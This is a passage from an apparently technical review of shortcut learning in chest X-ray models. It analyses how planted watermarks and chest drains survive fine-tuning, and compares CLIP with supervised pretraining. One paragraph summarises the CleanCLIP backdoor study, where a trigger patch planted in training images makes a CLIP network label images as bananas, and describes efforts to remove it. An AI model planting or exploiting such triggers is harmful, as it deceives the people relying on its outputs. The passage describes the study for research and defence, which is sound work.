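Deep networks can pick up such a shortcut very quickly. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) tested this with a texture added to small photographs in ten classes. Networks whose early training gave them little reason to use the texture were right on 30.5 percent of the test images where it pointed to the wrong class, and followed it on 6.8 percent. After one pass through fine-tuning data in which the texture predicted the class, they were right on only 4.7 percent and followed the texture on 82.7 percent. After 48 passes, they relied on it almost completely.

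If the shortcut is present but no longer predicts the label, fine-tuning pushes its weight towards zero. The model gives a healthy image with a watermark a score of 0.97, an error of 0.97 out of a possible 1, so each such image lowers the weight strongly. It gives a diseased image with a watermark a score of 0.998, an error of only 0.002, so these images barely raise the weight. The old shortcut causes mistakes on the hospital's own test images, so an ordinary AUC can reveal it. A hospital can create this situation deliberately by balancing its sample.

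Fine-tuning corrects the watermark weight slowly when few target images have the watermark. Suppose 5 percent of them do, half of those images show disease, and the lung weight stays at 1.5. With a learning rate of 0.1 and gradients averaged over the whole sample, the watermark weight falls by about 0.0024 per step, so it is still about 4.8 after 100 steps.

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, show how much the number of images can matter. They pretrained a ResNet-50 to tell men from women in photographs of faces, then fully fine-tuned it on 1,024 images to recognise one of 11 other attributes. They measured bias as the difference in false positive rates between women and men. For seven attributes, the fine-tuned network was no more biased than the most biased of three comparison networks pretrained on hats, fringes or chubby faces. For the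 other four (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes), it was more biased than all three.

The inherited bias was stronger when the attribute was closely linked to gender in the target data, and when it was harder to see than gender. For earrings, the difference between the pretrained networks disappeared at about 512 images, and for bags under the eyes at about 4,096. One percent of CheXpert falls between the two, though results from faces are only a rough guide to radiographs.

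### Photographs without the old feature

Salman and colleagues tested what happens when the target images lack the feature. They added a small yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet, left the labels unchanged and trained a ResNet-18. They then adapted the network to other photograph collections that contained no squares, added the square to new images and counted how often a correct answer became a wrong one. They compared the results with those of a network pretrained on unaltered ImageNet images, because a square can also cause errors by covering part of the picture.

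With a linear probe, the network pretrained on images with squares was more sensitive to them than the comparison network across the target collections. Full fine-tuning reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. Adding squares to more of the source images made the source network more sensitive, but how much of the effect survived adaptation was not clearly related to how many images had squares. Ignoring a weak shortcut at the source hospital may therefore be unsafe.

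Salman and colleagues repeated the experiment with other architectures on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The effect persisted with a linear probe, but with full fine-tuning every other architecture seemed more robust than ResNet-18. Their main results may therefore overstate how much of a shortcut survives full fine-tuning in other networks.

A second experiment used a natural feature, the presence of people. Its source photographs came from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and were chosen so that dogs always appeared with people and cats never did. The target sample had 485 cats and 485 dogs, with no people in any picture. After either a linear probe or full fine-tuning, the network was still highly sensitive to the presence of people. A comparison source network trained without any pictures of people was also slightly sensitive to them, perhaps because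 of other objects in the same scenes. The evidence for an inherited shortcut is therefore the difference in sensitivity between the two networks.

A similar test used a source collection of faces in which most of the men were old and most of the women were young. After fine-tuning on 5,000 young women and 5,000 old women, with no men, the network was still more likely to call a man old, whether or not the encoder was frozen.

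A shortcut can survive fine-tuning even if nobody planted it deliberately. ImageNet has classes for tennis balls and chain-link fences, but CIFAR-10 has neither. Salman and colleagues drew a yellow ball or a fence pattern over CIFAR-10 test images. Networks pretrained on ImageNet assigned too many of these images to particular classes, even after full fine-tuning, while networks trained only on CIFAR-10 were barely affected.

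Wang and Russakovsky attribute the difference between these results and their own mostly to frozen layers, since they always trained the whole network. Frozen layers can be only part of the explanation, because the sensitivity to people in the COCO experiment remained after full fine-tuning. The content of the target images probably matters at least as much. Wang and Russakovsky's target samples included both men and women, so training could correct the network's use of gender, whereas the COCO sample contained no images of people.

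### A new output layer and shared features

Unlike in the worked example, the old watermark weight is often gone when fine-tuning begins, because a new task needs a new output layer. Salman and colleagues replaced the last layer with a randomly initialized one, so any shortcut that survived must have been in the encoder.

Suppose the encoder learned at the source hospital to combine both features into one number, *z* = *x*₁ + 5*x*₂, since both predicted pneumonia. The target images have no watermarks, so *z* equals the lung feature, and a new classifier trained on them learns a weight of 1.5 for *z*. A healthy image with a watermark has *z* = −1 + 5 = 4, so its score is σ(1.5 × 4) = σ(6) = 0.998. The shortcut is stronger than in the original example, even though the classifier is new.

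If the encoder had kept the two features as separate numbers, a new classifier with weights starting at zero would have learned no weight for the watermark, and the shortcut would have disappeared. A new output layer therefore removes an old shortcut only if the embedding keeps the shortcut feature separate from the features the classifier needs.

Training the encoder as well does not necessarily solve this. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) shows that, in a network with two linear layers, full fine-tuning changes the encoder's features in directions covered by the training images and leaves them unchanged in all others. The output layer still changes, so an old feature's effect on the final score can grow or shrink.

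Kumar and colleagues were concerned that fine-tuning loses good features. Across ten tests, full fine-tuning averaged 85 percent accuracy on images like the training data, and a linear probe averaged 83 percent. On images that differed from the training data, fine-tuning averaged 59 percent and the probe 66 percent. Training a probe first and then fine-tuning did better than either method on both kinds of image, and changed the features 10 to 100 times less than ordinary fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues and the CheXDragon study used this order on radiographs. Because it changes the features less, it should also help to preserve an old shortcut, although Kumar and colleagues did not test that.

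In a deep network with nonlinear layers, features overlap. A filter that responds to the edges of letters may also respond to the edges of ribs, so training on images without a watermark can change how the network responds to a watermark. That change might weaken or strengthen the shortcut. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) looked for the layers responsible for shortcuts in fine-tuned networks and found that no single block accounted for them. Interactions between layers seemed to matter, so a deep network has no exact equivalent of the single watermark weight in the example.

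### Weight decay and long training

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, even a weight whose gradient is zero. Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset size*, write out the rule for AdamW, a common training algorithm. Each step multiplies the weight by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the weight decay setting, and then adds the usual update. Without any gradient, a weight that starts at *w*₀ becomes, after *T* steps,

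$$w_T = w_0\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-\eta_t\lambda)\approx w_0\exp\!\Big(-\lambda\sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t\Big)$$

How much this removes depends mainly on the number of steps. In one set of experiments, Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on ImageNet's 1.28 million images for eight passes in batches of 512, or about 20,000 steps. They used λ = 0.1 and tried peak learning rates up to 0.0003, with a schedule that averages about half the peak. At the highest rate, this is enough to shrink an otherwise untouched weight from 5 to about 3.7.

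With the 2,184 images in one percent of CheXpert, the same recipe takes about 40 steps and shrinks the weight from 5 to 4.997. Halving it would take about 46,000 steps, or more than 9,000 passes through the sample. Salman and colleagues' COCO fine-tuning ran for about 100 steps with a much smaller λ, 0.00005. Even allowing for momentum, which increases the effective learning rate about tenfold, their weight decay would have removed less than 0.03 percent of a weight that nothing else changed.

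The linear argument also leaves out how AdamW scales gradients. AdamW divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's recent typical size, so a weight with tiny gradients can move about as far per step as one with large gradients. A weight whose gradient is exactly zero still changes only through weight decay. But if something in the target images slightly resembles a watermark, such as a side marker, the old shortcut's weights could move more than under ordinary gradient descent.

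Very long training can also make an old shortcut matter less. When a sample has more features than images, a linear rule can usually separate its two classes perfectly, so the loss has no minimum and the weights keep growing. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) shows that the direction of the weights approaches the one that leaves the widest gap between the classes. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) points out that this direction does not depend on the initial weights. The old weight remains, but it eventually becomes small by comparison as the others grow.

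This happens very slowly, with the difference in direction shrinking roughly as 1/log *t* after *t* steps. Suppose that in the worked example the lung feature always agreed with the label. With a learning rate of 0.1 and averaged gradients, the lung weight would take about 1,500 steps to grow from 1 to 5, or about 300 passes through one percent of CheXpert in batches of 512. A healthy image with a watermark would then score 0.5. If the watermark weight were 10, the lung weight would need about 220,000 steps to reach it.

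### Unfamiliar images and biased samples

The theorem also implies that pretraining cannot correct a shortcut in the target data, because in the directions that the target images cover, the final weights depend only on those images. In the directions they don't cover, pretraining determines the weights. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use this as the basis for a rule of thumb for deep networks, that pretraining can help with unfamiliar inputs but not with biases in the fine-tuning data.

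To test the rule, they compared 55 pretrained networks, each fine-tuned on ImageNet, with 78 networks trained on ImageNet from scratch. Networks with higher accuracy on ImageNet also tend to do better on altered images, so each pretrained network's gain was how far its accuracy exceeded that trend. The largest gain on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of similar photographs, was 1.80 percent. Some of the gains on a set of drawings of the same objects were substantial.

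They also made four controlled changes to ImageNet. In one, half of the training images had a colour tint specific to their class, while the test images had random tints. In another, classes that were common in training were rare in testing. Neither test contained a new kind of image, and pretraining gave almost no extra robustness in either. Pretraining helped considerably in the other two, where the test images were tinted or upside down and the training images were not.

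In a test on natural images, Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell ImageNet photographs from drawings, and used it to find drawings similar to photographs. After adjusting for difficulty, they still found that pretraining helped much more on the other drawings. Only 162 of the 50,889 drawings counted as similar to photographs, so the accuracy for that group is uncertain.

In an exception to this rule, pretrained networks gained some robustness when 90 percent of the training images had the tint assigned to their class. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that pretraining helped the networks learn more from the few images with random tints. This could matter for a one percent sample, which may contain only a few images that contradict a shortcut.

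Pretraining on medical images may be another exception. In *Source Matters*, Juodelyte, Lu and colleagues (2024) compared networks pretrained on ImageNet with networks pretrained on RadImageNet, a collection of medical images that includes CT, MR and ultrasound but no X-rays. They fine-tuned both on small samples of chest X-rays or CT scans, including 248 X-rays for detecting lung masses. They added an artefact, such as a small text tag, to a chosen share of the diseased training images, then tested the networks on images where the healthy ones had the artefact instead.

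On ordinary test images, the two kinds of pretraining gave similar AUCs. When the artefact was a tag, the AUC for CT scans on the reversed test fell from 0.84 to 0.02 with ImageNet pretraining and to 0.22 with RadImageNet. When the artefact was slight smoothing, the AUC fell from 0.70 to 0.01 with ImageNet but only from 0.83 to 0.60 with RadImageNet. RadImageNet networks were also less affected by tags and smoothing on chest X-rays, but both kinds of network relied heavily on added noise.

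Pretraining clearly changed how much these networks relied on a bias in their fine-tuning data. But for tags and smoothing, that data included no healthy images with the artefact, so the reversed test images were unfamiliar. Under the rule, pretraining can matter for unfamiliar images.

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) describes a simpler case with photographs of cats and dogs in which colour was linked to the label. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch relied mainly on colour, while one pretrained on ImageNet relied more on the animal. ImageNet contains many cats and dogs, so the pretrained network already had features to tell them apart. Similarly, a chest X-ray encoder with good features for a disease might be less likely to pick up a new shortcut at the target hospital.

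An old watermark is different because the model learned that shortcut during pretraining. A watermarked image is unfamiliar to a model fine-tuned on images without watermarks, so the model's response still depends on pretraining. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that pretraining can cause this kind of harm and cite the tennis balls as an example. Palepu and Beam tested the idea on chest radiographs by adding watermarks to the pretraining images.

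## The watermark experiment: from MIMIC-CXR to one percent of CheXpert

Palepu and Beam added watermarks to Boston radiographs as a shortcut, trained networks on them, and then fine-tuned the networks on one percent of Stanford's images, which had no watermarks. Because they knew what the shortcut looked like, they could add the same marks to test images afterwards and see how the scores changed, whereas a hospital usually can't list the shortcuts in a model it adopts.

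### Five symbols for five findings

Palepu and Beam gave each of the five usual CheXpert findings its own symbol. They selected each MIMIC-CXR training image for marking with probability 0.9. In 90 percent of the selected images, they drew the symbol for every finding the image had. In the other 10 percent, they drew the symbol for every finding the image did not have. An image with only edema would get the edema symbol in the first case and the other four symbols in the second.

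For each finding, the symbol appeared on 81 percent of positive images (0.9 × 0.9) and 9 percent of negative ones (0.9 × 0.1), so its presence multiplied the odds of the finding by nine. On images marked in the same way, a classifier that used only the symbol would have an AUC of (0.81 + 0.91)/2 = 0.86, close to the 0.866 that a clean network achieved on unmarked CheXpert radiographs. But the symbols were sometimes missing or wrong, so a network could lower its training loss further by also learning to use the lungs.

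### Training four networks

All four networks used a ResNet-50 to encode the image. Two were supervised networks that learned from the five labels, one with clean MIMIC-CXR images and one with marked images. The other two were CLIP networks that learned from the radiology reports, again one with clean images and one with marked ones. The symbols never appeared in the reports.

The image encoder in the CLIP networks started from ImageNet weights, and the text encoder was a language model already trained on radiology reports, with all but its last layer frozen. The training loss matched two altered copies of each image to the report and to each other, so these networks also had some image-only training. Palepu and Beam trained all four networks for up to 50 passes through the data in batches of 32 and kept the version of each with the lowest validation loss.

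Palepu and Beam then fine-tuned all four networks on the same random one percent of CheXpert, about 2,240 images, for 100 passes at a tenth of the original learning rate. If the batch size stayed at 32, this took about 7,000 steps, compared with up to 350,000 in pretraining. The supervised networks simply continued training. The CLIP networks had no output layer for diagnoses, so they removed the text encoder and added a new layer with five outputs.

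They used zero-shot classification, which needs no classifier trained on labels, to test the CLIP networks before fine-tuning. For each finding, they averaged the text embeddings of 50 Boston reports that were positive for that finding alone. They then scored each image by the cosine similarity between its embedding and this average.

### The conflict test set

The test images were 234 CheXpert radiographs whose labels three radiologists had agreed on. For each finding, Palepu and Beam made two altered versions of this set. In the shortcut version, the finding's symbol appeared on every image with the finding and no others. In the conflict version, which they call adversarial, the symbol appeared on every image without the finding and no others.

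A network that ignores the symbols has the same AUC on all three versions. A network that relies only on the symbols has an AUC of 1 on the shortcut set and 0 on the conflict set. The conflict AUC is the probability that a diseased image without the symbol gets a higher score than a healthy image with it. A conflict AUC near 0 therefore means that the symbol outweighs anything the network detects in the lungs, though the network may still be able to recognise the disease.

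The clean networks are controls, because a symbol could also change a score by covering part of the chest or by looking unfamiliar. If these were the main causes, the clean networks' scores would change too.

This kind of test works only for a shortcut that someone already suspects and can add to an image. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) makes the same point with a cancer centre that puts a small timestamp on its X-rays. If researchers know the timestamp is an artefact, they can compare a model's predictions on pairs of images with and without it. Many cues are harder to draw than symbols and stamps. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) uses an image generator to add a chosen disease to a real radiograph while preserving the unrelated anatomy, so similar tests can use more realistic changes.

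### Before and after fine-tuning

The table gives the AUC on each version of the test set, averaged over the five findings.

| Network | MIMIC-CXR images | Fine-tuned on CheXpert | Ordinary | Shortcut | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Clean | No | 0.866 | 0.866 | 0.865 |
| Supervised | Clean | Yes | 0.867 | 0.869 | 0.866 |
| Supervised | Marked | No | 0.872 | 1.000 | 0.001 |
| Supervised | Marked | Yes | 0.814 | 0.992 | 0.012 |
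| CLIP | Clean | No | 0.749 | 0.765 | 0.737 |
| CLIP | Clean | Yes | 0.812 | 0.807 | 0.819 |
| CLIP | Marked | No | 0.686 | 0.946 | 0.165 |
| CLIP | Marked | Yes | 0.804 | 0.897 | 0.648 |

The symbols hardly affected the clean networks, so they did not hide much anatomy. The marked supervised network's predictions matched the symbols almost perfectly before fine-tuning, and a hundred passes through the unmarked Stanford images barely changed this. Its conflict AUC rose from 0.001 to 0.012, and edema was the only finding whose AUC ended above 0.001. This fits the gradient argument that training on images without symbols does little to change a network's response to them.

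The marked CLIP network improved much more, from 0.165 to 0.648, but it still used the symbols, as its AUC on the shortcut set was 0.897. An AUC of 0.648 means that it put 35 percent of pairs in the wrong order on the conflict images, compared with 20 percent on ordinary images. Palepu and Beam write that it fails "almost half of the time" on the conflict images, which overstates the error rate. The effect was largest for pleural effusion, where the AUC fell from 0.853 on ordinary images to 0.595 on conflict images. For atelectasis it fell only from 0.637 to 0.567.

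A simple model helps to compare the two networks. Suppose that the scores of healthy and diseased images follow bell curves of equal width, that disease raises the average score by *d* standard deviations, and that a symbol raises any score by *m*. Then

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{ordinary}}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt2}\right),\qquad \text{AUC}_{\text{shortcut}}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d+m}{\sqrt2}\right),\qquad \text{AUC}_{\text{conflict}}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d-m}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

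where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the fine-tuned marked CLIP network, the shortcut AUC gives *m*/*d* = 0.48 and the conflict AUC gives 0.56, so a symbol moved the score about half as far as the disease did. For the marked supervised network, the two estimates are 1.7 and 3.5. They disagree because the model is too simple for that network, and applying it to averages over five findings is crude, but in both estimates the symbol outweighs the disease.

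### Why the ordinary test does not reveal the shortcut

After fine-tuning, the marked supervised network had an AUC of 0.814 on ordinary images, and the clean CLIP network had 0.812. A hospital that tested both on its own radiographs would consider them equally good. On the conflict set, the marked supervised network scored 0.012 and the clean CLIP network scored 0.819.

The ordinary test was even more misleading before fine-tuning, because the marked supervised network's AUC of 0.872 was the highest ordinary score of any network at either stage. Its lead over the clean supervised network is too small to matter, but the score showed no sign of a problem. The network had learned to classify X-rays well from the lungs when no symbol was present and to ignore the lungs when one was.

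The marked supervised network's AUC on ordinary images fell from 0.872 to 0.814 during fine-tuning. About four fifths of this fall, which a hospital might take as a warning, came from atelectasis, where AUC dropped from 0.867 to 0.638. Both CLIP networks also ended at about 0.64 for atelectasis, though neither had been good at it before, while the clean supervised network kept an AUC of 0.844. Palepu and Beam don't explain this. The sample's atelectasis labels may agree poorly with the radiologists' labels, and the clean supervised network may have changed too little during fine-tuning to be affected. Without atelectasis, the marked supervised network and the clean CLIP network are still almost equal on ordinary images, at 0.857 and 0.855.

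A few marked images in the hospital's test set would not make the problem obvious either. Suppose that 5 percent of patients arrive with symbols on their radiographs, perhaps because another hospital referred them, and that the symbols have nothing to do with disease. In 90.5 percent of the pairs of one diseased and one healthy image, either both images have a symbol or neither does, and the AUC for these pairs should be about 0.814. In another 4.75 percent only the diseased image has one, and in the last 4.75 percent only the healthy image does. The overall AUC of the marked supervised network would be

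$$0.905(0.814)+0.0475(0.992)+0.0475(0.012)\approx0.78$$

This is only 0.03 lower than before, even though the network would rank nearly every healthy patient with a symbol above nearly every diseased patient without one.

The test set for these comparisons has only 234 images. If a quarter of them show a finding, an AUC of 0.81 for that finding has a standard error of about 0.036. The average over five findings is somewhat more precise. A difference of 0.002 between two networks could therefore easily be chance, but the difference between 0.012 and 0.819 is far too large to come from the choice of test images. Palepu and Beam report no repeated training runs, so it is unclear how much the marked CLIP network's 0.648 would vary with a different one percent sample or random seed.

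The table in their appendix shows an AUC of 0.812 for the clean CLIP network and 0.867 for the clean supervised one. This contradicts their statement that the fine-tuned CLIP models did as well as the supervised ones or slightly better. CLIP was slightly better for cardiomegaly and consolidation and worse for the other three findings. In this experiment, a hospital sure that its source images were clean would have had no reason to prefer CLIP.

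### Did image-text pretraining make the shortcut easier to forget?

Palepu and Beam conclude that networks trained on images and text "forget" shortcuts more quickly than supervised ones during fine-tuning. They measured each network only once before fine-tuning and once after, so they did not measure speed directly. The marked CLIP network also depended somewhat less on the symbols than the supervised one before fine-tuning.

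A more serious problem is that the CLIP networks received a new output layer before fine-tuning, while the supervised networks kept the one that had learned to turn symbols into diagnoses. Palepu and Beam confirm in their conference poster that the fine-tuning images and settings were otherwise identical. Either the pretraining or the new output layer could therefore explain why the marked CLIP network recovered more than the marked supervised one. Palepu and Beam do not discuss the output layer as an explanation, which is an inference from their description of the method.

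A new layer could have weakened the shortcut by giving the symbols no weight, if the encoder stored them separately from the signs of disease. Palepu and Beam don't mention training the new layer alone before fine-tuning the encoder, so the layer's early errors may also have changed how the encoder responded to the symbols.

To separate the two explanations, one could give the marked supervised network a new output layer too and repeat the fine-tuning. If its conflict AUC stayed near zero, the pretraining would be the better explanation. If it rose to about 0.65, the new layer would explain most of CLIP's advantage. The reverse experiment would be to train an output layer for the CLIP network on marked MIMIC-CXR labels before moving it to Stanford.

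Other studies suggest that the output layer is probably only part of the explanation. The yellow square that Salman and colleagues planted still affected a ResNet-18 after they replaced its last layer and fine-tuned the whole network. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that small local marks made a supervised network overconfident mainly in its later layers, while noise spread over the whole image did so in the earliest ones. If a network also links a watermark to a diagnosis in its later layers, replacing the last layer could remove part of that link.

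The most relevant evidence comes from research on backdoor attacks, in which someone plants a trigger in the training data. In *CleanCLIP*, Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) trained a CLIP network on three million captioned web images, 1,500 of which they had given a small patch and a caption about bananas. When they added the patch to test images of other things, the network classified 99.9 percent of them as bananas.

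Bansal and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoor with clean data. After further image-text training on 100,000 clean pairs, the patch still worked 99.8 percent of the time. Adding a second loss, which compared altered copies of each image and of each caption, lowered this to about 10 percent. Supervised fine-tuning on 50,000 labelled photographs brought it to zero, and so did fine-tuning on only 5,000.

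So image-text pretraining alone did not make the shortcut easy to remove. The shortcut disappeared when the network was fine-tuned on a supervised task, as the marked CLIP network was at Stanford. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the encoder adapting to the new task, but supervised fine-tuning also replaces the text-based classifier, so, as before, either change could explain the result.

Their zero counts only images classified as bananas, so the trigger could still push an image into some other class. In a test with a different trigger, a faint pattern blended into the whole image, they measured how far the trigger moved an image's embedding. The average distance was 1.62 in the backdoored network, 0.71 after supervised fine-tuning, and 0.4 in a network trained without the trigger. The fine-tuned encoder therefore seems to have kept some of its response to the pattern.

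### Attribution maps

Palepu and Beam also used integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each pixel contributed to a score. It gradually changes a black image into the radiograph, calculates at each step how sensitive the score is to each pixel, and adds up the results. To reduce noise, they averaged the resulting maps over several slightly altered copies of each radiograph.

The marked supervised network's maps concentrated on the symbols whenever they were present. The marked CLIP network's maps changed much less when symbols appeared, and they resembled the clean CLIP network's maps. Palepu and Beam took this as a sign that the two CLIP networks worked in similar ways.

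But they made all the maps before fine-tuning. At that stage the marked CLIP network had a conflict AUC of 0.165, compared with 0.737 for the clean one, so the two networks responded very differently to symbols. The maps are therefore poor evidence that CLIP was robust, and they cannot show what fine-tuning changed. Integrated gradients give identical maps for networks that compute the same function, but networks with similar maps may still compute different functions. A small symbol may also have little effect on a similarity measure averaged over a whole radiograph.

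Attribution maps have failed in other tests with planted cues. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) tested several methods on networks trained with known artefacts, including networks that estimate bone age from X-rays. The methods could locate a visible tag, but they also highlighted artefacts that the network did not use and were poor at detecting reliance on blur. A conflict test directly measures a cue's effect on the score.

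### Later work on planted marks and CLIP

No published study appears to have replicated the experiment on chest radiographs. But later studies of everyday photographs help explain why the marked CLIP network learned the symbols. Palepu and Beam had expected image-text training to ignore visual features with no counterpart in the text.

Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024) tested this idea more directly in *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*. They drew a different number on each photograph and added the same number to its captions. After fine-tuning, CLIP matched images to captions perfectly when the numbers were present, but without them it did worse than it had before fine-tuning. When only the photographs had numbers, fine-tuning did not make it worse.

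The hospital symbols fall between these two cases. They did not appear in the reports, but they usually matched the findings that the reports described. Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, provide a way to estimate their influence. For linear encoders and a simplified loss, they show that training makes the similarity between an image and a text approximately

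$$s \approx \sum_i\sum_j C_{ij}\,a_i\,b_j$$

where *aᵢ* are the features of the image, *bⱼ* are the features of the text, and *Cᵢⱼ* is the covariance between the two in the training data. An image feature that has nothing to do with the text has a covariance of zero and gets no weight, which fits the result for numbers drawn only on photographs.

Suppose a report mentions a finding exactly when the image is positive for it, and let π be the finding's prevalence. The covariance between the symbol and the mention is then (0.81 − 0.09)π(1 − π), or 0.72π(1 − π). For a perfect visible sign, present exactly when the disease is, the covariance would be π(1 − π). The symbol would therefore get 72 percent of the weight of a perfect sign, so it isn't surprising that the marked CLIP network relied on it heavily before fine-tuning.

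Palepu and Beam's explanation for CLIP's advantage is that matching a detailed report teaches more robust features than predicting a few binary labels. Xue and colleagues give this some theoretical support. In their analysis, rich captions help a network learn the features that identify an object even when a simpler background feature is almost as predictive. This benefit disappears if the captions are merely labels. A radiology report lies somewhere between a rich caption and a label, since it describes more than five findings but often in standard phrases.

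The evidence from large CLIP models is mixed. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) concludes that their robustness comes almost entirely from their training data, not from the contrastive loss. This finding can't explain the difference between the two marked networks in the hospital experiment, because both trained on MIMIC-CXR images with the same kind of marks. But it is a reason not to expect robustness from image-text training alone.

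Li, Evtimov and colleagues (*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, 2023) studied a watermark that occurs naturally in ImageNet, where many training pictures of cartons have Chinese characters across the middle. When they added similar characters to all the test images, a supervised ResNet-50 lost 26.7 percentage points of accuracy, while three zero-shot CLIP models lost between 3.6 and 4.9. Much of this difference seems to come from network architecture and size. A large supervised vision transformer trained only on ImageNet lost 6.2 points, close to the 4.4 and 4.9 lost by CLIP models of similar size.

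The CLIP models were still 12 to 16 points better at recognising cartons when the characters were present. Li and colleagues found that many carton pictures in the web data used to train CLIP have such watermarks too. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* that tests based on ImageNet's shortcuts may also overstate CLIP's robustness, because CLIP's training data contain different shortcuts.

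Written marks may be a particular weakness of CLIP. *From What to How* (2025) found that CLIP was more robust than linear classifiers to misleading visual associations in general, but significantly worse when an image contained text. In *Dyslexify* (2025), a CLIP model for chest X-rays encoded written marks more strongly than a similar model for skin lesions, possibly because so many radiographs have an "R" side marker. Palepu and Beam acknowledge that their planted symbols were more predictive than most marks on real radiographs. But real images also contain other cues. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) report signs that a medical CLIP model relies on chest drains.

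## Looking for shortcuts in real radiographs after adaptation

Palepu and Beam chose which images had a symbol, so they could measure the symbols' effect on each score. Nobody controls the cues in ordinary radiographs. Patients with a chest drain, for example, may also be sicker than other patients, or have had their X-ray taken in bed, and a model could respond to any of these. Researchers have looked for natural shortcuts by comparing patients with and without a suspected feature, predicting an image's source from its embedding, and editing images. They have also trained networks on data in which they control how often a cue appears with a disease.

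### Pneumothorax with and without a chest drain

Zech and colleagues warned that a model that has learned to detect chest drains, the tubes used to treat a pneumothorax, could miss the condition in untreated patients, for whom it can be life-threatening.

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019), a radiologist reviewed the errors of a DenseNet-121 trained on NIH images and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no chest drain. The radiologist then checked the test images and found a drain in 80 percent of the pneumothorax cases. The network's AUC was 0.940 for cases with a drain and 0.770 for cases without one. Its overall AUC of 0.87 therefore greatly overstates how well it finds untreated patients.

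These three figures are slightly inconsistent. If both groups of cases were compared with the same images without pneumothorax, the overall AUC should be 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77, or 0.91. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, which is small next to the 0.17 gap between the groups. Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, found the same pattern in the NIH collection and CheXpert.

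The bell-curve model used earlier for the planted symbols gives a rough estimate of how much the drains affected the score. Let *d* now be the effect of a pneumothorax on the score and *m* the effect of a drain. If images without pneumothorax have no drains, the pneumothoraces with a drain correspond to the shortcut test set and those without one to the ordinary set. Their AUCs of 0.94 and 0.77 then give *m*/*d* = 1.1, so a drain raised the score slightly more than a pneumothorax did. On a conflict test, where the pneumothoraces have no drain and the other images do, this network would do no better than chance. The estimate assumes that pneumothoraces with and without drains are equally easy to see. Drained ones might be easier, because doctors drain large ones more often than small ones, or harder, because the drain has already let out some of the air.

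### The smaller gap in MedCLIP

Pedersen and colleagues trained linear probes on MedCLIP's image encoder with 69,625 NIH images. For pneumothorax, the final probe had an AUC of 0.840 on images with drains and 0.812 on images without. This small gap of 0.028 doesn't mean that MedCLIP relies less on drains than the DenseNet did.

The reason is that Pedersen and colleagues also divided the images without pneumothorax by whether they had a drain. Every image in the drain group therefore has one, so the drain raises all the scores in that group without changing their order. In the bell-curve model, both AUCs equal Φ(*d*/√2) however large *m* is. A conflict test would be more informative. The test set has 973 pneumothoraces without a drain and 10,494 images labelled as having a drain but no pneumothorax, but Pedersen and colleagues do not report an AUC for the comparison between these two groups.

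The drain labels are also a problem. Human annotators had marked drains only on the images with pneumothorax. For the rest, Pedersen and colleagues used labels from a DenseNet-121 that Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) had trained on those annotations in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*. That network labelled 46 percent of the test images without pneumothorax as having a drain, which seems far too many, even though doctors also use drains for other conditions. Pedersen and colleagues also inspected five images it had labelled as having no drain, and three of them had one.

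If the labels were accurate, we could not use the small gap to judge how much MedCLIP relies on drains. If they were close to random, both groups would contain a similar mix of images without pneumothorax, and a small gap would suggest a weak shortcut. The labels' actual accuracy is somewhere between these two cases.

The probe also overestimated the probability of pneumothorax, both with and without drains, though slightly more without them. Pedersen and colleagues measured confidence at each depth of the network as the distance between the predicted probability and 0.5. In the later layers, confidence was higher for images without pneumothorax if they were labelled as having a drain. But probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 are equally far from 0.5, so the higher confidence could mean either more false alarms or more certainty that the patient had no pneumothorax.

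*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) avoids this ambiguity by using the predicted probability of pneumothorax. This probability was consistently higher on images with drains, whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax, in both sexes and in both collections. This is better evidence that the drain affects the score, although something else about patients with drains could still be responsible.

Sourget and colleagues tested six CLIP models without training a classifier. They scored each image by comparing its similarity to the phrases "Chest Pneumothorax" and "Chest No Findings", and measured performance as the area under the precision-recall curve, adjusted for how common the finding is. Five of the six models did better on images with drains, by 0.09 to 0.30. According to the abstract, all six did, but the results section excludes CXR-CLIP from this finding. That model's AUC for pneumothorax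 on MIMIC-CXR was only 0.45, so its lack of a drain advantage is little evidence of robustness.

None of these drain studies shows what adaptation to a new hospital does. Sourget and colleagues used no target labels, and the NIH was not a new hospital for MedCLIP because its pretraining data included the RSNA set, which consists of NIH radiographs.

### A drain shortcut learned from 2,307 images

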